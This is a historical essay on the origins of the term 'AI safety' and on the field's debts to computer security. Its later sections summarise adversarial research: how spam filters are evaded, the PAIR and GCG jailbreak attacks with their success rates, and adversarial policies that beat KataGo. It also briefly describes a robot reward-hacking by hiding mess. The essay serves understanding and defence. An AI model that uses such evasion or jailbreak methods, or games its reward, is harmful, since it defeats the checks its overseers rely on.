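People worried about dangerous machines long before 2010, and many of them used the word "safe", but that isn't the same as using the term "AI safety". "Safe AI" describes a kind of machine, and "the safety of AI" describes a property that a machine may or may not have. Of the three, only "AI safety" can name a subject that people study or work in.

"Safety" came up almost as soon as the Singularity Institute existed. In about November 2000, a member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technology enthusiasts, pointed out that speakers on nanotechnology always mentioned safeguards. He asked the institute's people, "Are yall thinking safety?", and whether they would have an off switch. Brian Atkins, the institute's director, quoted the question in his reply, *Re: Humor*.

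SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued for years, is the obvious place to look for "AI safety" next. A sample of its messages contains several near misses:

- December 2002: Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, quotes Hibbard on "the key to human safety", which Hibbard thought lay in controlling the values that guide a machine's learning.
- 9 May 2003: Hibbard writes of "creating safe AI" and "an analysis of safe AI" in his critique of the institute's guidelines.
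- Late May 2003: Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, warns of "unsafe AI". The message he is answering, from Yudkowsky, asks for a regulation that would improve the chances of "a safe Singularity".
- June 2006: Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, writes of "human safety" and of designing an AI's motives "to produce safe behavior".

In the 2006 message, Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether a machine trained to value human smiles might fill the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard had criticized Yudkowsky for years, but he still called this outcome a "failure of friendliness". Yudkowsky's word had become standard even among people who disagreed with him, so there was no urgent need for another name for the subject.

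The institute's first bulletin is better negative evidence than any single message, because it describes all of the organisation's work. *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004) covered fundraising, research, volunteers and a planned website called "3 Laws Unsafe", timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. It refers to "Friendly AI", "moral AI", "humane AI research" and "the movement for a safe singularity", but never to "AI safety". If the phrase had been in regular use at the institute in May 2004, it would probably have appeared alongside these other names for the same concern.

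The term "AI safety" does not appear in this sample of SL4 messages, but the full archive holds thousands. Ruling out an earlier use would require an exact-phrase search of the whole archive and of LessWrong posts from 2009 and 2010.

The research on expert systems is an even more likely source. John Fox called his 1990 editorial "Safe expert systems", and used the heading "Safety in AI decision making and planning systems" for a 2001 message about his book. Dozens of engineers and doctors were writing about the same problems in the 1990s, and one of them could easily have shortened "safety in AI" to "AI safety". Nobody appears to have searched the full text of their journals for the phrase, so any claim about its first appearance in print is provisional.

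Later titles don't establish who first used the term. MIRI titled its 2014 interview with Fox "John Fox on AI safety", but MIRI chose that wording, more than twenty years after his editorial. *Timeline of AI safety* applies the term to much older material, beginning with the legend of the Golem of Chełm, from the first half of the seventeenth century. Its entry on machine ethics offers better evidence for a coinage, because it gives the year, 1987, and quotes the passage in which Waldrop called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics". Yampolskiy's paper contains a sentence of that kind for "AI safety engineering", but not for "AI safety".

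### How Yampolskiy got the credit

The earliest dated version of the claim found is in a University of Louisville interview from July 2024, nearly thirteen years after the talk. The interview gives no evidence beyond the paper. Yampolskiy's entry in a popular online encyclopedia says only that people consider him to have coined the term, citing the university's interview and a news article from September 2025. The same encyclopedia's article on AI safety credits him with introducing "AI safety engineering", which matches what he wrote.

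In an October 2025 UofL News article, the university strengthened its wording to "literally coined" without offering new evidence. The article's next sentence more modestly describes him as "one of the first computer scientists to formally research AI safety".

That year the Lifeboat Foundation gave Yampolskiy its Guardian Award. Its announcement, *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025), names the Thessaloniki paper as the source and directs readers to the university's interview. Much of the rest closely resembles the encyclopedia entry. Both describe, in similar words, his term "intellectology" for the study of forms of intelligence, his theory of "AI-completeness", and his 2018 proposal to build "Achilles' heels" into dangerous AI. One text probably borrowed from the other, or both drew on the same biography. The encyclopedia entry also cites the foundation's biography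 of him. The claim on all these pages leads back to the paper and one interview, although the pages may look like separate authorities.

The story reached a much larger audience through podcasts. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Yampolskiy's September 2025 appearance on The Diary Of A CEO had more than 11 million views on YouTube alone. No known document supports the 2010 date in that episode's programme notes. The date may be a mistake, or it may come from a memory of his fellowship at the institute.

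None of these accounts mentions a search for earlier uses, and none cites a passage in which Yampolskiy claims to be naming "AI safety". He did introduce "AI safety engineering", a term that few people now use. Somebody probably shortened it to "AI safety" in his biography after that phrase became famous, which gave him credit for something much bigger.

### Which of the four achievements are his

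Yampolskiy was almost certainly not the first person to write "AI" and "safety" together. Murray's comment shows this unless he wrote it much later than his references to the coming months suggest. There is also public evidence in the LessWrong post, which is several months older than the talk, and in the 2010 paper if its wording is original. The usual claim can be true only if all three sources were misdated or altered.

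He wasn't the first to use the phrase as the name of a subject either, since both Murray and the LessWrong author had already done so. He may have been the first to do it in an academic publication. No earlier academic example has turned up, but the literature on expert systems may contain one, so this conclusion is much weaker.

His claim to have proposed a field is the strongest of the four. In the paper he named the field, set it a grand challenge, pointed to work that had already begun and called for journals and conferences. No earlier proposal for a field called "AI safety engineering" has come to light. Others, including Yudkowsky with Friendly AI, had proposed similar research under other names, so he gets credit for the name and the programme but not for the idea of studying how to make AI safe.

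Nothing in the history of the claim shows that his paper led others to adopt the name "AI safety". In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger dates the term's adoption to around 2015, four years after the talk.

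## How "AI safety" became the name of a field, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 the established name for the subject was still Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI". Many of the people who would take up "AI safety" around 2015 disliked that name, and they spent the few years after 2012 arguing about what should replace it. They often argued in public, so their reasons are on record.

### The trouble with "Friendly AI"

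One complaint was that nobody used the term "Friendly AI" consistently. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a LessWrong post from about 2012, collected some of the definitions in use. The Singularity Institute described a Friendly AI on its website as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had written of "AI systems designed to be of low risk". Muehlhauser and Salamon required "a stable, desirable utility function", meaning fixed goals of the right kind.

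A machine can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. It might be low-risk only because its builders keep it locked up, whatever its goals. The post's author worried that writers were slipping from the broad meaning to the narrow one, so that everyone's wish for beneficial AI could look like an argument for one particular design. Some critics, including Ben Goertzel, used "Friendly AI" to mean only Yudkowsky's theory. This was awkward for the field because anyone who rejected the theory seemed to be rejecting the subject as well.

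The institute first changed its own name, becoming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It did so mainly because Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference and people might confuse the two organisations. MIRI (2013) also reported that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The announcement didn't mention "Friendly AI" and left open what to call the research.

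Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, took up that question about a year later in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*. He thought the old term sounded whimsical and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. He considered these replacements:

| Name | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI, or AGI safety | Easy to understand. People like being safe, and governments like to say they are funding safety. | Researchers might reply that nobody can make such a machine safe. |
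| High-assurance AGI | Computer scientists already use "high assurance" for systems such as autopilots. | Nobody would believe in that much assurance for an AGI. |
| AGI control | It brings containment to mind, which sounds achievable. | It might sound like enslaving sentient robots. |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical AGI". | It sounds like cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics. |

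He disliked "ethical AGI" partly because many people regard philosophy as confused and unproductive, a reason similar to Yampolskiy's complaint about machine ethics. "AGI safety" was his "least-disliked" option.

The longest objection in the comments is evidently Yudkowsky's, since Muehlhauser's answer treats the commenter as the person who picked "Friendly AI". He thought "safe AI" gave the wrong picture of the problem, as if engineers could remove a few dangers by adding a conscience module instead of getting the machine's goals right from the ground up. He also thought the word would put off MIRI's supporters, most of whom were enthusiastic about technology. They associated "safety" with campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified food, and heard it as a demand to spend unlimited money on tiny risks. He added that he couldn't imagine the computer security expert Bruce Schneier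 backing anything called "safe computing", because everyone in that field knows that perfect safety doesn't exist.

Muehlhauser replied that Schneier "happily works in a field called 'computer security'". "AI safety", like "computer security", names an effort that may only partly succeed, while "safe AI" implies a successful result. He conceded that "safety" might suggest patching a short list of faults, but thought this was easy to explain once people were listening. MIRI most needed brilliant researchers, and a "whimsical home-brewed term" made them harder to attract. Another commenter, who discussed the risks of AGI with parts of the British government, could never use "Friendly AI" in those meetings. Muehlhauser ended up preferring "AGI safety", or "AI safety" for audiences who didn't know what AGI meant.

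So computer security had some influence on the choice, as a model for wording the field's name. A few commenters went further and wanted to call the subject "secure AI". One pointed out that the work would probably draw on provably secure computing and that talk of security gets organisations to spend money. Others objected that the phrase suggests protection against hackers, and one of them wrote that a secure facility keeps outsiders out but may well have nuclear bombs inside.

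### "Alignment" in 2014

At about the same time, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, used a different word, "alignment", in a comment for the website Edge. In a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reposted, he called for machines "provably aligned with human values" and described the "value alignment problem".

Russell explained the problem by describing a system that can affect *n* features of the world but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them. In pursuing the objective, the system will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values. For instance, a factory controller told only to maximise output would pollute as much as it could if every extra tonne of pollution allowed slightly more output. If people care about one of the neglected features, the system does what they asked but produces a result they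 didn't want.

Russell thought researchers would have to solve value alignment even for fairly unintelligent machines, and he wanted them to see it as part of AI itself, much as containment is part of research on nuclear fusion. So even at the start, "alignment" didn't refer only to superintelligence. In *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a LessWrong discussion of Russell's comment, one reader saw a commercial advantage in the new wording, but called this "just a branding suggestion". The reader argued that a company whose share-trading program rewrites itself would pay for proof that the program will still try to make a profit, but would be less interested in an institute concerned with "the friendliness of AI".

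MIRI adopted the word on 23 December 2014, when it published *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), defined an aligned system as a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". That left researchers with three problems: making a machine pursue its goals reliably, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the machine helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

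They gave an example of why testing wouldn't be enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a search program meant to make an oscillator had instead turned a circuit board's tracks into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody had foreseen this solution, and a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed it.

Soares and Fallenstein's definition of "aligned" is stricter than the one most people use now, because it requires a machine's goals to be beneficial. A machine that faithfully carries out its owner's plan to rob a bank is aligned in today's usual sense, since it does what its user intends, but it would not meet Soares and Fallenstein's definition.

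According to the wiki entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* on the Alignment Forum, a site for researchers in the field, "AI alignment" replaced "friendly AI" from around 2015, but usage remained mixed. In June 2015, six months after co-writing the alignment agenda, MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, introduced the institute in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* as studying "technical problems of long-term AI safety".

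### The open letter of 2015

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) summarised the open letter that followed as a call to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The version printed in *AI Magazine*, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015), lists all three founders of DeepMind among its lead signatories. It names computer security among the disciplines that the research would need, alongside economics, law and philosophy.

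A list of research priorities accompanied the letter, and the institute also produced a longer version, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. Much of it covers ordinary problems, such as unemployment, privacy and who pays when a self-driving car crashes. It also covers machine ethics, including how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. In this programme, safety research plainly didn't have to replace machine ethics.

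The survey divides the technical work into four parts:

- Verification: proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted.
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by people without authorisation.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running.

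All four headings appear twice, first for near-term systems such as self-driving cars and then for machines that might surpass people. Researchers who thought superintelligence was science fiction could therefore use the same vocabulary as those who feared it.

But the name for this broad programme was "robust and beneficial AI". The survey's introduction and table of contents don't use "AI safety". The phrase had a narrower meaning where it appeared in January 2015. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed the letter. It listed Russell and the DeepMind founders among the scientists, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as the safety researchers. Four days later Elon Musk gave $10 million for research of the kind the letter called for. Stop Killer Robots,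 a campaign against autonomous weapons, quoted him as saying he had signed because "AI safety is important".

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The broad programme and the name came together in June 2016, when Dario Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful things that an AI system does because of bad design, without anyone intending them. Their main example was a cleaning robot that might go wrong in five ways:

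- It knocks over a vase because the quickest route goes through it (a negative side effect).
- It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up (reward hacking).
- It can't ask its owner about every object it finds, so it has to learn from very little feedback (scalable oversight).
- It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

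Weld and Etzioni's disk-cleaning softbot had the first of these problems in 1994. Amodei and his colleagues, however, described all five in terms of machine learning and proposed experiments that an ordinary laboratory could run. They knew about Bostrom's scenarios but thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without them. They treated security, privacy and fairness as related topics outside their own subject, so the paper that did most to establish "AI safety" among machine learning researchers left deliberate attacks out of its definition.

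### Testing Krueger's account

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger cites this paper as his example of how the term "AI safety" made concern about human extinction respectable by also covering things like car crashes. The documents support his account of the motive. Muehlhauser wanted a name that researchers and officials would take seriously, and the reader who proposed "goal alignment" wanted one that would appeal to business. Amodei and his colleagues also made the subject easier to accept by setting extreme scenarios aside.

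They support him less well on the order of events. People around the Singularity Institute were using "AI safety" by 2011, and in 2014 Muehlhauser wrote that researchers regularly discussed "AI safety" without annoying anyone else in AI. CSER's usage suggests that the phrase was associated with people who feared superintelligence before anyone broadened it. Muehlhauser thought the phrase was worth using with some audiences despite its breadth, which he considered a loss of precision.

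The result could also have come about without strategists. Amodei had objected in 2011 that the framework of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was too vague to be useful, and someone with that objection might have written his 2016 paper simply to make the subject more precise. Krueger presents his account as his own view of the community's purpose. It is probably right about some of the people involved, but the surviving documents can't show how many.

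His account of the reaction is better supported. Once "AI safety" covered everything from broken vases to human extinction, some researchers wanted to return to a narrower term. Andrew Critch titled the research agenda he wrote with Krueger "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety". In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Critch explained that he had avoided "AI safety" because the term was deliberately vague. He wanted readers to see existential risks as something they couldn't put off. Krueger similarly complains that the old division into "short-term" and "long-term" safety, which the 2015 survey used, implied that the threat to humanity was far away.

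Krueger saw the effect of the broader meaning when he became a research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute. Yarin Gal, a fellow director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. By 2021, when Krueger wrote his doctoral thesis, "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work to prevent extinction. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

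### Governments adopt the name and drop it

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said its purpose was to understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. By February 2025 the word "safety" had become a political liability. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that month, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" and that he had come to talk about opportunity instead.

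The same week, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng argued in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025) for using the second term instead of the first. He accepted that people do harm with AI, for example by making sexual deepfakes, and wanted to stamp this out. But he thought "AI safety" located the danger in the technology instead of in its use. Nobody talks about "laptop safety", he wrote, because whether a laptop is safe depends on what someone does with it. "Responsible AI", in his view, puts the duty on the people who build and use applications. He also thought the Bletchley summit had slowed European AI without making anyone safer.

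Ng's exception weakens this argument. He agrees that an aeroplane can be unsafe if it is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Whether AI is more like a laptop or an aeroplane depends on how often it does harm when nobody is misusing it, which has to be found by experiment. A program that only answers questions may be close to the laptop, but one that carries out long tasks by itself is closer to the aeroplane, because its user can't check every step and even a simple search can find a solution its designers never imagined, as happened with Bird and Layzell's oscillator.

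On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work wouldn't change, but the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

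Critics focused mainly on what the government had ruled out. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, was deeply concerned that bias was now explicitly outside the government institute's scope, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics. Bias can do serious damage without an attacker, for instance when a benefits office uses a program that wrongly flags one group of claimants for fraud.

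The renamed institute also continued work unrelated to crime. In July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which deals with machines that pursue the wrong goals. Kyle's assurance was therefore roughly true for research on advanced AI, and the new name describes only part of the institute's work.

The American change went further. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partner scientists, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". The removed terms included "responsible AI", which Ng had wanted to use in place of "AI safety".

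That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that standards would no longer hold innovators back. As in Britain, much of the testing continued after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. The centre would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, under voluntary agreements with companies. It would also look for hidden risks in foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome to American firms.

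Krueger blames the Trump administration and technology companies for associating "AI safety" with "wokeness" so that they could dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks the field had made this easier, because early attempts to align language models concentrated on racial and gender bias. The name covered a broad range of concerns, which had made it respectable in 2016 but exposed it to attack in 2025. People who worried only about extinction were drawn into an argument about bias, the part of the subject they had worked on least.

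### What should "AI safety" cover?

Some philosophers have defended the breadth. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe three ways of drawing the boundary:

- The Safety Conception: research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception: the field is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause.
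- The Engineering Conception: the field is a branch of safety engineering, and research belongs to it if it uses that discipline's methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked but often act on one of the other two. For example, a 2024 study of the community described its members as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe this narrower meaning is as old as the phrase, which fits the early uses around the Singularity Institute.

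The Engineering Conception is the closest of the three to Yampolskiy's original proposal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite his article with Joshua Fox among the works that link AI safety to safety engineering, but they criticize a stricter view, which holds that only engineering counts as AI safety. That view would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. It would also exclude the review boards for AI research that Yampolskiy recommended in 2011, so he can't have held it himself.

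They give two reasons for the broad definition. First, language models produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs for the same reason, which is that both are in the text they learned from. Second, most technical safety research uses existing models and applies to small harms as much as to large ones. Limiting the field to catastrophic harms would therefore separate work that belongs together. However, they don't want the field to absorb all of AI ethics, because research on who may legitimately hold power over others, or on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, often has an aim other than preventing harm.

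The second part is practical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine one research community that chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and others that restrict themselves to catastrophes or to engineering. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the others' restrictions would exclude some good projects. They add that if work on catastrophes is the most valuable, the first community will prioritize it anyway.

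This comparison makes the broad definition look better than it may be in practice. They stipulate that the first community chooses well, but a definition can't make anyone do so. Funders might accept the broad definition and still prefer to fund work on harms that are easy to measure, since nobody can measure whether a project has prevented an extinction. Critch feared a similar kind of neglect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see the opposite danger, that companies will talk about distant catastrophes while resisting useful regulation now. Both dangers are plausible, and no definition can settle which is worse, because that depends on how likely the catastrophes are.

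Their recommendations are easier to accept than their general argument. They want research on social harms and on catastrophes to appear at the same conferences, and they think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Colleagues who disagree about extinction could still benefit from both changes.

### One field or two?

The renaming of the British institute turned the older question of whether safety and security are separate subjects into a practical one. The two recent papers cited at the start of this history, by Lin and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, distinguish the two terms and argue that AI needs work on both. The 2015 survey had made security one of four parts of a single programme. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and define AI safety without regard to whether anyone intends the harm. Their definition covers both a terrorist's use of a chatbot and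 a chatbot's own mistake, and their overview of the field includes tests against a simulated attacker. The British government has done the reverse by placing research on machines with the wrong goals under security.

Usage hadn't settled by late 2026. The British institute had kept its new name, while the international scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit was still called the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Krueger, researchers again use "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction, although in the report the term also covers much else.

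The choice of word matters most for harms that are serious but neither catastrophic nor deliberate. An example is a program that recommends the wrong dose of a cancer drug, the kind of error John Fox was trying to prevent in the 1990s. This is a clear case of AI safety for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, and for Amodei and his colleagues in 2016. But it falls outside the Catastrophic Conception, and it has no obvious place on the list of dangers that the British government gave when it changed "safety" to "security".

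## How much of AI safety research descends from computer security

Where the research came from is a separate question from how it got its name. The label "AI safety" could have spread for reasons of presentation while the methods came from computer security, or even from the effort to keep bots out of online games. If they did, there should be evidence in what researchers cite, in the careers of the people who built the field and in the ideas they work with.

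### What the field's historians cite

In their history of AI existential safety, Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone describe three periods. Before 2000, the work was mostly speculation by I. J. Good, Vinge and others. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to use decision theory to analyse advanced AI as a rational agent that picks the action with the highest expected value. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the book and the success of deep learning attracted money and researchers, and experiments became common. Burden and his co-authors cite neither Yampolskiy's 2011 paper nor any research on game bots, and don't count computer security among the field's origins.

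This is one history, and it covers only the most extreme risks. A history of accidents and attacks would give security more space, since the 2015 open letter listed it among the disciplines that AI research would need. The literature does cite Yampolskiy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, cite his article with Joshua Fox, but that article is mainly about the goals of very intelligent machines, and even his 2011 paper contains only one sentence on his own research on recognising bots. People can also pass on ideas without citing anyone, so the lack of citations is only moderate evidence against descent from computer security.

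### Where the researchers came from

Several prominent early researchers came from outside computer security. Yudkowsky taught himself and worked outside universities. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Russell had spent decades in mainstream AI. Of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei had trained as a physicist, Paul Christiano came from theoretical computer science, and John Schulman had worked on robots that learn by trial and error.

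Some AI safety researchers did come from computer security. Nicholas Carlini, who became known for breaking published defences of neural networks, earned his doctorate in security at Berkeley. But he entered AI safety after the field had a name, and he didn't come to it through online games. Of the few famous researchers considered here, only Yampolskiy is known to have started with game bots, though so small a group may not represent the field.

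### The security mindset

In 2008 Bruce Schneier wrote about a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer posted a card with an address on it, and the manufacturer sent live ants there. A friend of his was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anyone he named. He called this way of thinking the "security mindset" and contrasted it with ordinary engineering, which concentrates on making things work rather than on how someone could make them fail.

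MIRI took the idea directly from Schneier. Muehlhauser discussed it in a 2013 post, "AI Risk and the Security Mindset", and Yudkowsky developed it in a pair of dialogues in 2017. Yudkowsky distinguished the mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. In one of his examples, an ordinarily paranoid designer encrypts a website's password file in case it is stolen. A designer with the security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, using a function that nobody knows how to reverse, so the site depends much less on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to similarly reduce the number of assumptions that have to hold.

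He had already asked for "professionally paranoid awareness" in 2001, five years before Yampolskiy's first paper on poker players. Computer security therefore had some influence on this part of the field's thinking, but there is no known evidence that bots did.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the comparison with security is misleading. A security technique that works 99 per cent of the time may be worthless, because attackers will find the other 1 per cent. But if a training technique gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time, the training process won't adapt to defeat it, because training involves no attacker. This is a good objection to assuming an attacker at every stage. It is weaker after training, when outsiders can look for the system's mistakes, and it doesn't help if training has already produced a system with bad goals.

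### From spam filters to adversarial examples

Security's largest technical contribution is probably adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems under deliberate attack. Much of the early work was about spam. A simple statistical filter gives each word a weight:

weight = log (frequency in spam ÷ frequency in ordinary email)

A spam filter can give each word a weight, add up the weights in a message, and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5. A message containing three suspicious words with weights of 3, 2 and 2 has a total of 7, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds two words that are common in office email, each with a weight of −1.5, the total drops to 4 and the message gets through.

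In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest change that will fool the filter, and the filter's designer tries to anticipate it. A year later Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that spammers could get half of their blocked messages past a filter by adding 150 words or fewer. If they could send test messages and see which ones got through, they needed only 30. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley classified the possible attacks, separating those that corrupt a system's training data from those that only probe the finished system.

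Lowd and Meek's result shows why Yampolskiy and Govindaraju didn't want their card test to show a bot when it had misread a card. Both pairs of researchers faced people who adapted their programs for money. But the first spam papers appeared before Yampolskiy's work on poker, so they can't have descended from it.

The connection between spam filters and AI safety isn't simple either. In 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and six colleagues found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it, for instance by labeling a school bus an ostrich. They were trying to understand neural networks, not defend them. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli later pointed out that many people dated adversarial machine learning from this discovery and overlooked a decade of earlier security research.

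Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other's methods ever since. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes how researchers trained networks to resist attacks that calculated their change to the input in a single step, and attackers switched to calculating it in several. Researchers then developed defensive distillation, a new way of training networks, and attackers found ways around that too.

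### Red teaming

A red team is a friendly group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The American military used the name in Cold War exercises, where the red team played the Soviet side. Computer security adopted the practice long before AI companies did, and game bots played no part in its spread to AI. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University automated red teaming by having one language model write test questions for a chatbot, which uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies.

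*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, then testing the defender with established attacks that adapt to their target. In one attack, PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. PAIR succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the original model and 7.2 per cent against the defender. Another attack, GCG, searches for strings of text that needn't make sense to a person. Its success rate fell from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. This improvement was smaller, probably because the training had concentrated on attacks in readable language.

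### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Research on programs that attack game-playing AI resembles Yampolskiy's early work more than anything else in today's field does. The best-known attacks are on programs that play the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

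KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network rates possible moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions explored. With no search, the 2022 version played about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe, and with 4,096 visits per move it was far better than any human.

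Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out a threat model before attacking the Go program KataGo. The attacker plays as an ordinary opponent and can only place stones or pass. The attacker can also run a copy of KataGo on any position and see its output, but can't read the numbers inside the network. KataGo doesn't learn during the attack. These assumptions are realistic for a program that people can run at home.

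The researchers trained an attacking network as follows:

1. The network starts with random settings, so at first it plays terribly.
2. It plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own side of each game, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.
3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Its first opponent is an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passes a set level, it moves on to a stronger version or one that searches more.

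Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under KataGo's scoring rules, KataGo's territory didn't count while the stray stones were on it, so the attacker won. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

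Human players would normally have removed those stones before counting, so this win depended on a technicality. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program. This attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

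This "cyclic" attack won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against the corrected KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 36 of 50 games against the original program at ten million visits, a setting that can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attack took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, much more than the first attack needed.

The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. Wang and colleagues wanted this result, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would only have been a stronger player. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which means doing better than people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. KataGo is superhuman, but the attack steers the game into positions where KataGo's play is far from perfect.

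People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Pelrine won while giving his opponent an advantage, which is unusual. Even Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed an advantage to win by ordinary play when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. The Chinese news site Guancha reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he had a head start of two stones and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and building territory.

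### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 test games against a version that searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different cycle.

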